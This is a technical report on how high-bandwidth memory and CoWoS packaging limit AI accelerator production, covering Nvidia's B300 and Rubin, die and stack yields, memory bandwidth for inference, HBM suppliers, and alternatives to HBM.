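# High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as limits on AI accelerator production

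## What an AI accelerator is made of and who makes the parts

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Companies train and run their models on these packages, often on tens of thousands at a time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same work. Each accelerator contains many separate pieces of silicon from different factories, although people usually call it "a chip".

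The three most important inputs to an AI accelerator are the logic die, which does the computing; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds data and feeds it to the logic die at high speed; and advanced packaging, which connects the two with far denser wiring than a circuit board allows. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much hardware the AI industry uses, treats these as the critical components in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A shortage of any one can slow the growth of computing power for AI, and only a handful of companies make each.

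### The parts of one accelerator

Nvidia's B300, part of the company's Blackwell Ultra generation, is a convenient example because its specifications have settled and it made up 63% of the accelerators Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Two logic dies sit at the centre of the package. A die is a single piece of silicon with circuits on its surface, and these two are about as large as current machines can make. Together they have 208 billion transistors, the switches that do the computing. Nvidia joins the dies with a link that moves 10 terabytes of data per second, so software can treat them as one processor.

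Eight stacks of HBM sit beside the logic. Each stack holds 12 dies of DRAM, the standard type of working memory in computers and phones, piled on a base die that connects the stack to the rest of the package. Together the stacks store 288 gigabytes (GB), or 36 GB per stack and 3 GB per DRAM die. Data can move between the memory and the logic at up to 8 terabytes per second. If this rate, called the memory bandwidth, is too low, the logic sits idle until more data arrives.

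A single B300 contains 96 DRAM dies, eight base dies and two logic dies, 106 in all. They rest on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that connects logic and memory. The interposer sits on a package substrate, a larger board with coarser wiring that links everything to the circuit board below. The finished assembly is called the package. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles most of these packages, calls its process Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, or CoWoS.

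Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon spent $52.1 billion on accelerator components in 2025. They spent $31.5 billion of that, about 60%, on memory. Another $8.3 billion went to CoWoS packaging, $7.0 billion to logic dies, and the remaining $5.3 billion to circuit boards, power delivery and other small parts.

Nvidia's newer accelerator, Rubin, has the same basic layout. Nvidia describes two logic dies at the size limit, now with 336 billion transistors, and up to 288 GB of HBM4, a newer generation of memory, again in 12-high stacks. In January 2026 the company gave Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, it has since lowered the figure to 19.2, still 2.4 times the B300's.

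### Why a wafer gives so few large dies

Factories make dies in batches by printing the same circuit all over a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across, and then sawing it up. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and gives it a name such as "5 nm" or "3 nm". A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same area, though the number no longer measures anything on the die. TSMC makes the B300's logic on 4NP, a process in its 5 nm family, while Rubin uses a 3 nm process.

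A die can only be as large as the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The machine prints circuits by projecting light through a patterned plate called the reticle. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each Rubin die at around 800 mm², right at the limit. Nvidia uses two dies per accelerator because the machines cannot print a single die twice as large.

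A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough on paper for 88 dies of 800 mm². The real number is lower. Rectangles fit badly into a circle, and the outermost few millimetres are unusable. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is

N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the usable diameter and S the area of one die. The first term is the area of the disc divided by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. With 3 mm lost at the edge, d is 294 mm and the answer is about 62. For a die of 100 mm², roughly the size of a smartphone processor, the same formula gives about 610. The large die has eight times the area, but the wafer holds only a tenth as many.

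Yield is the share of units that leave a manufacturing step in working order. It falls as dies get larger, because a flaw anywhere on a die can ruin all of it. Suppose 95% of 100 mm² dies work. An 800 mm² die covers eight such areas, and if flaws fall at random, all eight are clean only 0.95⁸ of the time, or 66%. The loss in practice is smaller, because designers rescue some flawed dies by switching off the damaged part. Epoch AI gives 50–85% as the typical yield for logic dies on advanced nodes. At that yield, a wafer with 62 dies produces 31 to 53 good ones. Each B300 uses two, so one wafer supplies enough for 15 to 26 accelerators.

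Companies and analysts count capacity in wafers per month, but "wafer" can mean a logic wafer, a DRAM wafer or a packaging wafer. Packaging is counted this way because TSMC also builds its interposers on 300 mm discs. A B300's interposer has to carry two 800 mm² logic dies and eight memory stacks, each about 11 mm by 11 mm in Epoch AI's model. Together they take up nearly 2,600 mm² before any gaps, and the formula above then gives about 13 interposers per wafer. A factory that makes 10,000 logic wafers a month therefore supports a quite different number of accelerators from one that handles 10,000 packaging wafers a month.

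### From wafer to shipment

Machines build the circuits on a leading-edge logic wafer by depositing, patterning and etching one layer after another, which takes months. Epoch AI has roughly estimated how long the later steps take, counting backwards from the day the finished accelerator ships.

TSMC completes the logic wafer about ten weeks before shipment. Technicians then test the dies on the wafer and saw them apart, which is called dicing. Testing and dicing take one to four weeks. By this point a memory maker has produced and stacked the HBM on its own production lines, since packaging cannot begin without it.

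Packaging starts about eight weeks before shipment. The packaging line mounts good logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer and attaches the interposer to the substrate. Final assembly and testing take up the rest of the eight weeks. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because a failed package is scrapped along with its working logic dies and memory. Epoch AI puts the yield at 95–99% for the mature version of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the newer version that Nvidia adopted for Blackwell.

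These are typical values that vary by product. The industry estimates behind them range from 8 to 14 weeks for the logic and from 6 to 10 weeks for the packaging. The values cover only the accelerator, which manufacturers such as Foxconn still have to build into servers and racks before a data centre can switch it on.

Accelerators sold in one quarter consist largely of components from the previous quarter, so a packaging shortage in spring shows up in summer sales figures. Epoch AI assigns about 77% of the accelerators' logic, and two-thirds of their memory and packaging, to the earlier quarter.

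In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at cost, across the stages of production. Raw materials made up $3.8 billion, and Epoch AI assumes that about half of the accelerator portion was HBM bought ahead of assembly. Another $8.8 billion was work in progress. Epoch AI estimates that about 70% of those units had entered packaging and the rest were logic dies waiting to be packaged. The remaining $8.8 billion was finished goods, including some 700,000 units of an older model, the H200, which Nvidia was apparently holding for Chinese customers until export rules allowed the sale.

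### The firms

Nvidia and AMD design their accelerators and pay other companies to make them. Google and Amazon also outsource the manufacturing of the accelerators they design for their own data centres, and they rely on partners to do part of the engineering and deal with the factories.

| Part or step | Main firms |
|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia; Google, with Broadcom; AMD; Amazon, with Marvell and Alchip |
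| Leading-edge logic wafers | TSMC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with some work at Amkor and SPIL |
| Package substrates | Kinsus, Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Unimicron |
| Servers and racks | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others |

Nvidia is by far the largest buyer of packaging and memory among the accelerator designers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 59% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 and 69% of the HBM, measured by value. Google came second in both, with roughly 13% of the packaging and 8% of the memory.

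Analysts usually estimate that TSMC holds about 90% of the world's advanced-node capacity, though that figure may include an older node that current accelerators no longer use. TSMC also dominates packaging, so most logic dies go from one TSMC facility to another for packaging. Two packaging specialists, Amkor and SPIL, are taking on more of the work. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it was expanding advanced packaging capacity with both. It also signed agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, which every package needs.

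Memory is the one major input with real competition, and the order of the three suppliers is changing. South Korea's SK Hynix has led for years. In the second quarter of 2026, it had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung had 33%, and the American firm Micron had 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) In the previous quarter, SK Hynix had 58% and Samsung had 21%.

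Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reported an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that put Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred these figures from South Korean export statistics by region, so the exact gap is not reliable. But a Samsung lead would fit what the market research firm TrendForce said in June, that technical problems with HBM4 were delaying customers' approval of SK Hynix's product. A memory maker cannot sell stacks for a new accelerator until the accelerator's designer has approved them, so fewer than three suppliers may be available in practice.

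### All the parts at once

Nvidia delivers more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, according to a report from a company event in December (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). Each rack holds 72 accelerators and each accelerator has eight HBM4 stacks, so 1,000 racks need 576,000 stacks, or 6.9 million DRAM dies if every stack is 12 dies high. They also need 72,000 substrates and 144,000 logic dies, which take about 2,700 to 4,600 wafers at the yields given earlier. If Rubin's interposer is about the size of the B300's, the racks need some 5,500 packaging wafers as well.

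Designers have a little room to change an accelerator's memory configuration. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*, described reports that Nvidia had asked Samsung and SK Hynix to supply more Rubin memory in stacks of eight DRAM dies. An 8-high stack uses a third fewer dies than a 12-high one and, if the dies are the same, holds a third less data. The reasons reportedly included heat and packaging yield as well as scarce memory. The change does not seem to have reached the main product. In early November, the official memory capacity of the 72-accelerator rack, as reported by PCWPlus, still worked out to 288 GB per accelerator.

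Within a single accelerator design, one part cannot substitute for another. Nvidia cannot make up for a missing memory stack with an extra logic die, and a surplus of one part stays in inventory until the others arrive. Four supply chains therefore have to deliver in proportion, though each grows at its own pace. The number of accelerators that can be built is limited by whichever part is scarcest relative to the amount each accelerator needs.

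## Why AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory

Memory is the largest component cost of an accelerator because the logic dies can do arithmetic far faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. This gap matters more for AI than for most software because a large model consists of billions of numbers, and an accelerator may have to read most of them to produce a single word.

Memory bandwidth is separate from memory capacity, which is the amount of data the memory can hold. Too little bandwidth makes a model run slowly, and too little capacity can stop it from running on an accelerator at all. At 8 terabytes per second (TB/s), the B300 takes 36 milliseconds to read its 288 GB once. Doubling the capacity would let it hold a model twice as large, but reading the full memory would then take 72 milliseconds. If the bandwidth were doubled instead, the reading time would fall to 18 milliseconds,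 with no room for a larger model.

### The roofline rule

Whether memory bandwidth limits a program depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved. Multiplying two long lists of 16-bit numbers pair by pair and adding up the results takes one multiplication and one addition for each four-byte pair, or half an operation per byte. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind, contrasts this with multiplying two large grids of numbers, where each number is read once and used in many products, so the intensity can reach hundreds of operations per byte.

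Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed the standard way to turn intensity into speed. A program can run no faster than the lower of two limits:

speed = min(peak compute, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

A program's maximum speed rises with its intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved from memory, until it reaches the chip's peak compute. The threshold intensity is peak compute divided by memory bandwidth. By Nvidia's figures, a B300 can do about 4.5 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which puts its threshold at roughly 560 operations per byte. A program that performs only 56 operations per byte can use at most a tenth of the chip's peak compute.

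Nvidia lists 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin, so the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth has risen to about 910 operations per byte. For 16-bit numbers the ratio has fallen from about 280 to 210, because Nvidia put most of the extra arithmetic into the smaller formats. The trend is clearer over a longer period. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. Computer architects call this gap the memory wall.

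### Generating text with a 70-billion-parameter model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the model cannot produce them all at once.

A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up 70 GB at one byte per parameter and fits on a single B300 accelerator. To produce each token, the accelerator has to read every parameter, which takes 8.75 milliseconds at 8 TB/s. A single user therefore gets at most 114 tokens per second.

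The B300's arithmetic units could generate tokens far faster than its memory allows. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 140 billion operations, and the B300 could do that many 32,000 times a second. With one user, it works at about 0.4% of its peak. The roofline rule gives the same answer, since two operations per byte is about 0.4% of the 560 needed to reach peak. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also gives a figure of one to two operations per byte for generating single tokens.

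Real systems can fall well short of even the 114. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed four Nvidia GPUs generating text for one user with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The L4, a small GPU with slow memory, reached 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the much faster H100 reached only 27%. More bandwidth therefore does not automatically bring a proportional increase in speed, at least for small models and one user. Fixed delays between steps probably matter less for a 70 GB model, which takes much longer to read.

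Because the hardware is so expensive, companies usually process conversations from many users in a batch. The accelerator reads each parameter once and applies it to one token from every conversation in the batch. A batch of ten conversations raises the intensity from 2 operations per byte to 20. At about 280 conversations, the intensity reaches the B300's corner, and arithmetic speed replaces memory bandwidth as the limit on this part of the work.

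All users share the model's parameters, but each conversation also has its own data. To choose the next token, the model compares the current token with all the earlier ones, a step called attention. To avoid reprocessing the earlier tokens each time, the software stores two sets of numbers for each of them, the keys and the values, in a key-value cache (KV cache). Each conversation's cache grows with every token, and the accelerator has to read all of it to generate the next one.

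How To Scale Your Model calculates the size of the key-value cache for Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. For each token, each of the model's 80 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values, each made up of 128 numbers. At one byte per number, this comes to 163,840 bytes per token. The cache for a conversation of 32,768 tokens, about the length of a short book, takes up 5.4 GB.

For small batches, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives the shortest possible time for one step as

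time = (parameters + conversations × cache per conversation) / bandwidth

with the parameters and caches in bytes. On a B300, 218 GB remain after loading the 70 GB model, enough for 40 conversations of 32,768 tokens. One step then means reading 285 GB and takes 36 milliseconds. Each user gets 28 tokens per second and the accelerator produces about 1,100 in total, ten times as many as it would with one such conversation but only 3.5% of what the arithmetic allows.

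More capacity alone would not help much at this point. The accelerator would still have to read 5.4 GB for every token in a long conversation, which at 8 TB/s limits the total to about 1,500 tokens per second, however many such conversations fit in memory. With short conversations of 1,000 tokens each, 280 conversations need only 46 GB of cache, and the total could reach about 19,000 tokens per second.

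Model designers can shrink the cache. Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, stores separate keys and values for each of its 40 attention heads, the units that make the comparisons. How To Scale Your Model calculates that if groups of five heads shared them, as heads do in later Llama models, a batch of 64 conversations with 8,192 tokens each would need 112 GiB in total instead of 455 GiB, and would fit on eight of Google's small TPU v5e accelerators. Maximum output at that batch size would rise from 923 to 3,757 tokens per second. Developers can also store parameters in fewer bits. At half a byte per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks to 35 GB and the limit for a single user doubles.

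### Training, long contexts and reasoning

Before replying, a model processes the user's prompt in a phase called prefill. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the model can process them together, and each parameter the logic reads serves hundreds or thousands of tokens. The model then generates its reply one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth usually limits decode. For Alibaba's model Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) found that decode needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

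Conventional training resembles prefill in that the accelerators process large batches of existing text, reuse each parameter many times and are more often limited by arithmetic speed than by bandwidth. But training also needs a lot of memory capacity. While a model processes a batch, the accelerators store the intermediate results of each layer and read them back later to work out how each parameter should change. The optimiser, which makes those changes, also keeps running statistics. How To Scale Your Model estimates that training a 13-billion-parameter model might take 40 GB for the parameters, 100 GB for the optimiser and around 2.5 TB for the intermediate results. Running the same model after training takes 26 GB plus the KV cache.

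Reinforcement learning makes training more like decode. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training then makes the successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary text generation and needs just as much memory bandwidth. If a model does the scoring, it has to generate text too. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, called reinforcement learning the main driver of AI progress and argued that much of what pre-training used to achieve now depends on it.

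Reasoning models add to the load by generating a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Those tokens all come from decode and stay in the cache. Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that contexts (the text a model takes into account at once) regularly exceeded hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 200,000 tokens, the cache in the Llama example would grow to 33 GB per conversation, and a B300 would have room for only six such caches beside the model. Operators have responded by serving reasoning models in smaller batches, which raises the cost of each token.

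Many recent models also use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. Ma and Patterson cite DeepSeek-V3, which has 256. This saves arithmetic, but all the experts still have to be in memory, and each one processes fewer tokens. If every token used 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 256 tokens would give each expert only 8 tokens on average. The operator would need a batch 32 times as large to reuse each expert's parameters as often as an ordinary model reuses its own. Of the trends that Ma and Patterson review, only diffusion, in which a model produces all output tokens together and refines them, mainly increases the demand for arithmetic.

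Some of this demand is a response to supply. Patel and colleagues argue that developers fill any new memory within months by making models larger and contexts longer, and relax the techniques that had saved space. If they are right, developers partly choose how much memory a model needs, and if they had to, they could use less by accepting shorter contexts, smaller models or more engineering work.

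### Memory per accelerator, from the H100 to Rubin

Nvidia has raised memory capacity and bandwidth at different times. The last two columns of the table apply the example above to each accelerator. They show the highest speed for one user of a 70 GB model, ignoring the cache, and the number of 32,768-token conversations that fit in memory alongside the model.

| Accelerator | Memory type | Capacity | Bandwidth | Tokens per second, one user | Long conversations that fit |
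|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM3 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 48 | 1 |
| H200 | HBM3E | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 69 | 13 |
| B200 | HBM3E | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 114 | 22 |
| B300 | HBM3E | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 114 | 40 |
| Rubin | HBM4 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 274 | 40 |

The H200's figures come from a comparison by Nvidia, reproduced by the cloud provider AceCloud. The capacities for the two Blackwell models, the B200 and B300, are the physical capacities of their memory stacks. Nvidia lists somewhat less for complete servers. Nvidia's (2026) datasheet for its eight-GPU B200 server gives 1,440 GB, or 180 GB per accelerator.

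Memory capacity grew 3.6-fold and bandwidth 5.7-fold from the H100 to Rubin. The B300 has 50% more capacity than the B200 but the same bandwidth. The extra capacity helps with long conversations but not with a single short one. Rubin has the same capacity as the B300 but more bandwidth, largely because an HBM4 stack has twice as many data connections as its predecessor.

Rubin's 19.2 TB/s figure applies to the 72-accelerator rack that Nvidia began shipping in volume in 2026. The eight-accelerator server has less bandwidth. It lost 26% of its planned bandwidth and 300 GB of its total memory capacity, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). Patel and colleagues expected the next model, Rubin Ultra, to have 1 TB of memory, but with memory scarce, Nvidia has reportedly tested designs with as little as 192 GB, according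 to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*.

The largest models do not fit on any one of these accelerators. A trillion parameters at one byte each would fill more than three Rubins, not counting the memory that conversations need. Operators therefore divide the model among many accelerators, each of which reads its own share. Their combined bandwidth is about 1,400 TB/s for a full rack, but the accelerators have to exchange results at every step, and the time this takes reduces the gain.

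### Whether other kinds of memory could replace HBM

Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that all leading accelerators for generative AI used HBM and that designs built around other memory performed worse. This is still broadly true of accelerators for training and general use. It is too strong for decode, where designs without HBM are now sold commercially, though mostly to work alongside accelerators that have it.

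Ordinary DRAM modules show what HBM is competing against. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, an HBM4 stack delivers about 1,640 GB per second and draws 40 watts. A DDR5 module, the usual type in servers, delivers 51 GB per second and draws 12 watts. It would take 32 modules and nearly 400 watts to match one stack, and Rubin has eight stacks, each faster than the one in the comparison. On the other hand, HBM has been getting more expensive. Its price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while that of DDR4, an older server memory, fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. (Memory prices of every kind then jumped in 2026.)

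Operators often run prefill and decode on separate servers, so they can choose different memory for each. An alternative to HBM can therefore be useful even if it suits only one of the two.

**SRAM** is memory built into the logic die from the same transistors as the arithmetic units. It is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon. Nvidia's Groq 3, the latest in a line of processors that began at the start-up Groq, has 500 MB of SRAM with 150 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Wccftech. That is almost eight times Rubin's bandwidth but less than a five-hundredth of its capacity. The chip performs 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so its roofline corner is at only 8 operations per byte. A batch of four conversations is enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, whereas Rubin would need about 450.

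This speed requires many chips. The 70 GB model would need 140, and each 32,768-token conversation would need another 11. If the 140 chips read their parts of the model one after another, they would finish in about half a millisecond. Ignoring delays in passing data between chips, that would allow about 2,100 tokens per second for a single user, compared with Rubin's limit of 274. But each Groq 3 has 98 billion transistors, so 140 of them contain 41 times as many as one Rubin. They would also serve more users than one Rubin, and the cost per token would not rise nearly that much. Even so, the design saves HBM by using more logic silicon, and much of the benefit goes to customers who will pay extra for fast replies.

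The Groq 3 LPX, a rack of these chips, entered full production in August 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia Groq 3 LPX enters full production for faster agentic AI inference*). Nvidia sells it for use alongside Rubin racks and projects that the combination will deliver up to 35 times more output per megawatt for trillion-parameter models with long contexts.

Cerebras, an American company, makes each processor from a whole wafer, which gives it far more SRAM than one die can hold. Ma and Patterson are sceptical of the original approach taken by Cerebras and Groq. They write that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory, and both companies later had to add external DRAM. Cerebras has nevertheless found customers for fast decode. Its revenue was $180 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 74% in a year, with much of the growth coming from OpenAI (杨, *Cerebras电话会：“快速推理需求是无限的”，明年一季度上线AWS Bedrock*).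 The company is working with AMD and Amazon's cloud business on systems in which GPUs handle prefill and Cerebras processors handle decode. It also announced a deal with Microsoft in November (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*). Cerebras's revenue is still small compared with the nearly $8 billion a quarter that the big accelerator designers spent on memory in 2025.

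**GDDR7** is the DRAM used in gaming graphics cards. It sits in separate chips on the circuit board around the processor, so it needs neither stacking nor an interposer. It offers less bandwidth than HBM, but this matters little in prefill. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the main multiplications in Llama 3 70B do several thousand operations per byte, well above Rubin's corner at 910, so a processor with a fraction of Rubin's bandwidth could keep its arithmetic units busy. 3dtested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* describes the Rubin CPX, an accelerator with 128 GB of GDDR7 that Nvidia planned for prefill. In late 2026, however, the racks that Nvidia lists for the Vera Rubin platform do not include the CPX, which leaves GDDR7 without a place in Nvidia's current top-end systems. GDDR7 would also be a poor substitute for HBM in decode, which begins once the prompt has been processed.

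**LPDDR** is the low-power DRAM used in phones and laptops. It stores about five gigabytes per watt, compared with roughly one for HBM4, but delivers less than half of HBM4's bandwidth per watt. Nvidia uses it alongside HBM. Each Vera, the general-purpose processor that accompanies two Rubin accelerators, has up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X. A full rack can hold 54 TB of LPDDR5X and 20.7 TB of HBM4. Vera's memory moves 1.2 TB/s, so if the accelerators had to read the 70 GB model from it for every token, a user would get 17 tokens per second.

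LPDDR works much better for data the accelerator needs only occasionally. When a user stops typing for ten minutes, the software can move the conversation's KV cache out of HBM and fetch it again later. At 1.2 TB/s, reading back a 5.4 GB cache takes about 5 milliseconds, while rebuilding it from the text would take a Rubin at least a quarter of a second. Patel and colleagues describe this practice as already common in 2025, with active caches in HBM, less active ones in ordinary DRAM and rarely used ones on solid-state drives. It frees HBM capacity for more conversations, but the active ones still need as much bandwidth as before.

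Flash memory, the storage in solid-state drives, may eventually replace some HBM. SanDisk has proposed stacking flash dies as in HBM, and SK Hynix is helping to develop the technology. Ma and Patterson estimate that one such stack could hold 512 GB, over ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and be read at a similar rate. Flash wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to respond. It could hold a model's parameters, which stay fixed while the model is in use, but the KV cache changes with every token and would have to stay in DRAM.

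## How high-bandwidth memory is made and why it uses so much capacity

HBM is fast mainly because it has many data wires. Each wire carries data only slightly faster than one in an ordinary memory module, but a stack has 16 or 32 times as many. The wires reach the upper dies through vertical connections in the silicon. Making those connections and stacking the dies takes space, adds steps and ruins some dies, so a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.

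### Bandwidth from many wires

A stack's bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the rate per wire:

bandwidth in gigabytes per second = wires × gigabits per second per wire / 8

Memory bandwidth is the number of data wires times the speed of each wire, divided by 8 to convert bits to bytes. An ordinary DDR5 module has 64 data wires, each running at 6.4 gigabits per second (Gb/s), and delivers 51 GB/s. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 wires, and at 8 Gb/s each they deliver 1,024 GB/s. Eight such stacks provide the B300's 8 TB/s.

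JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, doubled the number of wires to 2,048 in the HBM4 standard of April 2025. At the standard's top rate of 8 Gb/s per wire, one stack delivers 2,048 GB per second.

| Generation | Year | Data wires | Gb/s per wire | GB/s per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1 | 128 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2 | 256 |
| HBM2E | 2020 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 |
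| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 1,024 | 8 | 1,024 |
| HBM4 | 2025 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 |

The two "E" generations are faster versions of existing standards. For these, the table gives SK Hynix's rates and the year the company began mass production. For the others, it gives the year of the standard.

Nvidia requires faster memory than the HBM4 standard does, so a stack can meet the standard and still be too slow for Rubin. Rubin's 19.2 TB/s requires 2.4 TB/s per stack, or 9.4 Gb/s per wire. The 22 TB/s that Nvidia announced in January would have required 10.7 Gb/s per wire. Micron's December *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) give a speed of over 11 Gb/s for the company's own HBM4.

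The amount of memory in a stack depends on the number of dies and how much each one holds. The HBM4 standard allows up to 16 DRAM dies of 24 or 32 gigabits each, for a maximum of 64 GB per stack. Rubin's stacks hold 36 GB each.

### From DRAM wafer to finished stack

To make the DRAM for an HBM stack, manufacturers first build memory cells on a wafer, much as they do for other DRAM. They then etch thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fill them with copper to make through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical connections that carry signals and power between the dies. SK Hynix's HBM4 has more than 20,000 TSVs, according to *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), ServeTheHome's notes on the company's August conference talk. The company listed uneven processing and copper contamination among the main difficulties at this stage.

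After forming the TSVs, the memory maker adds layers of metal wiring to the front of the wafer. The TSVs still end partway through the silicon, so their lower ends must be exposed. The memory maker attaches the wafer to a carrier wafer for support, grinds down the back and etches away the last of the silicon around the copper. Other machines then plate tiny solder-tipped metal bumps onto both faces, where each die will connect to its neighbours. The top die of a stack needs no TSVs, has bumps on one side only and is thicker so that it can withstand later handling.

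Sources disagree on how thin the other dies are. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026) gives around 50 micrometres (µm) for SK Hynix's 16-high HBM4, while TrendForce cites 30 µm. Sixteen dies of 50 µm would be 800 µm thick, more than the 775 µm that the standard allows for the whole stack, so 30 µm is more plausible. Silicon that thin bends and breaks easily.

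The memory maker cuts the DRAM wafers into dies and stacks them on the base die. The TSVs are only about 40 µm apart, and Patel and colleagues write that the bonding machines have to place each die to within a few micrometres, sometimes to within less than one. The machines must also press evenly, because a slight bend in one layer carries over into the layers above.

Manufacturers have two established ways to join the dies. Samsung and Micron have used thermocompression bonding with a non-conductive film (TC-NCF). A machine places a die with a layer of film on the stack, heats and presses it until the solder joins and the film fills the gap, then repeats this for every layer. SK Hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). It places all the dies first, melts the solder in every layer in a single heating step, then fills the gaps with liquid moulding compound, which also forms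 the protective body of the stack.

For a 12-high stack, TC-NCF needs twelve full bonding cycles, while MR-MUF needs one reflow and one moulding step, and SK Hynix can process many stacks together. Patel and colleagues therefore consider MR-MUF far more productive. They also say SK Hynix's moulding compound carries heat away better than the film. According to ServeTheHome's notes, SK Hynix said nearly the opposite, that TC-NCF offers high productivity and lower thermal resistance while MR-MUF copes better with the bending of thin dies. Patel and colleagues are probably right about productivity, because the notes were typed live and it would be odd for SK Hynix to credit its rivals' process with these advantages. It is harder to tell which process handles heat better, since that also depends on the materials and the number of bumps.

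Finally, the memory maker tests the finished stack before it goes to the accelerator's packaging line. If the stack is faulty, the company loses 12 DRAM dies and a base die, far less than would be lost by scrapping a whole package.

### How small losses add up in a stack

Every bond in a stack has to work. If each one succeeds with probability y and failures are independent, the share of good stacks is

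stack yield = yⁿ

where n is the number of bonds. A stack of 12 DRAM dies on a base die has 12 bonds.

| Yield per bond | 8 bonds | 12 bonds | 16 bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |

If 99% of bonds succeed, a memory maker has to stack about 113 DRAM dies to sell 100 of them in 12-high stacks, and about 117 to sell 100 in 16-high stacks. If 98% succeed, it has to stack about 127 and 138. Flawed dies that slip through the earlier wafer test reduce yield in the same way. If 1% of the dies that pass are bad and 1% of the bonds fail, the yield per layer is about 98%.

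Actual losses are higher than the formula's estimate because failures are not independent. Patel and colleagues give the example of dies that do not lie perfectly flat. A small tilt may be acceptable in one layer, but the tilts add up, and a die near the top can end up too far out of line to connect. Taller stacks also need thinner dies, so the yield per bond tends to fall as the number of bonds rises.

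Patel and colleagues nevertheless think that memory makers lose more on the DRAM wafers than in stacking. A die near the top of a stack receives its power through all the dies below it, and the voltage drops on the way. DRAM draws especially large currents when it refreshes its cells, which it must do constantly to keep its data. In HBM3E, SK Hynix spread the power TSVs across the whole die instead of keeping them in two groups, and used almost six times as many TSVs as before. This cut the voltage drop by up to 75%. Each maker has its own TSV layout, and if the layout is poor, dies that look fine on the wafer may fail to reach their speed within the power and temperature limits of a stack.

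### Three wafers for one

The TSVs and the circuits around them leave less room for memory cells. According to Patel and colleagues, SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, while one of its DDR4 dies stores 0.296. Storing the same amount of data therefore takes 1.85 times as much silicon in HBM3 as in that DDR4, even if every die works.

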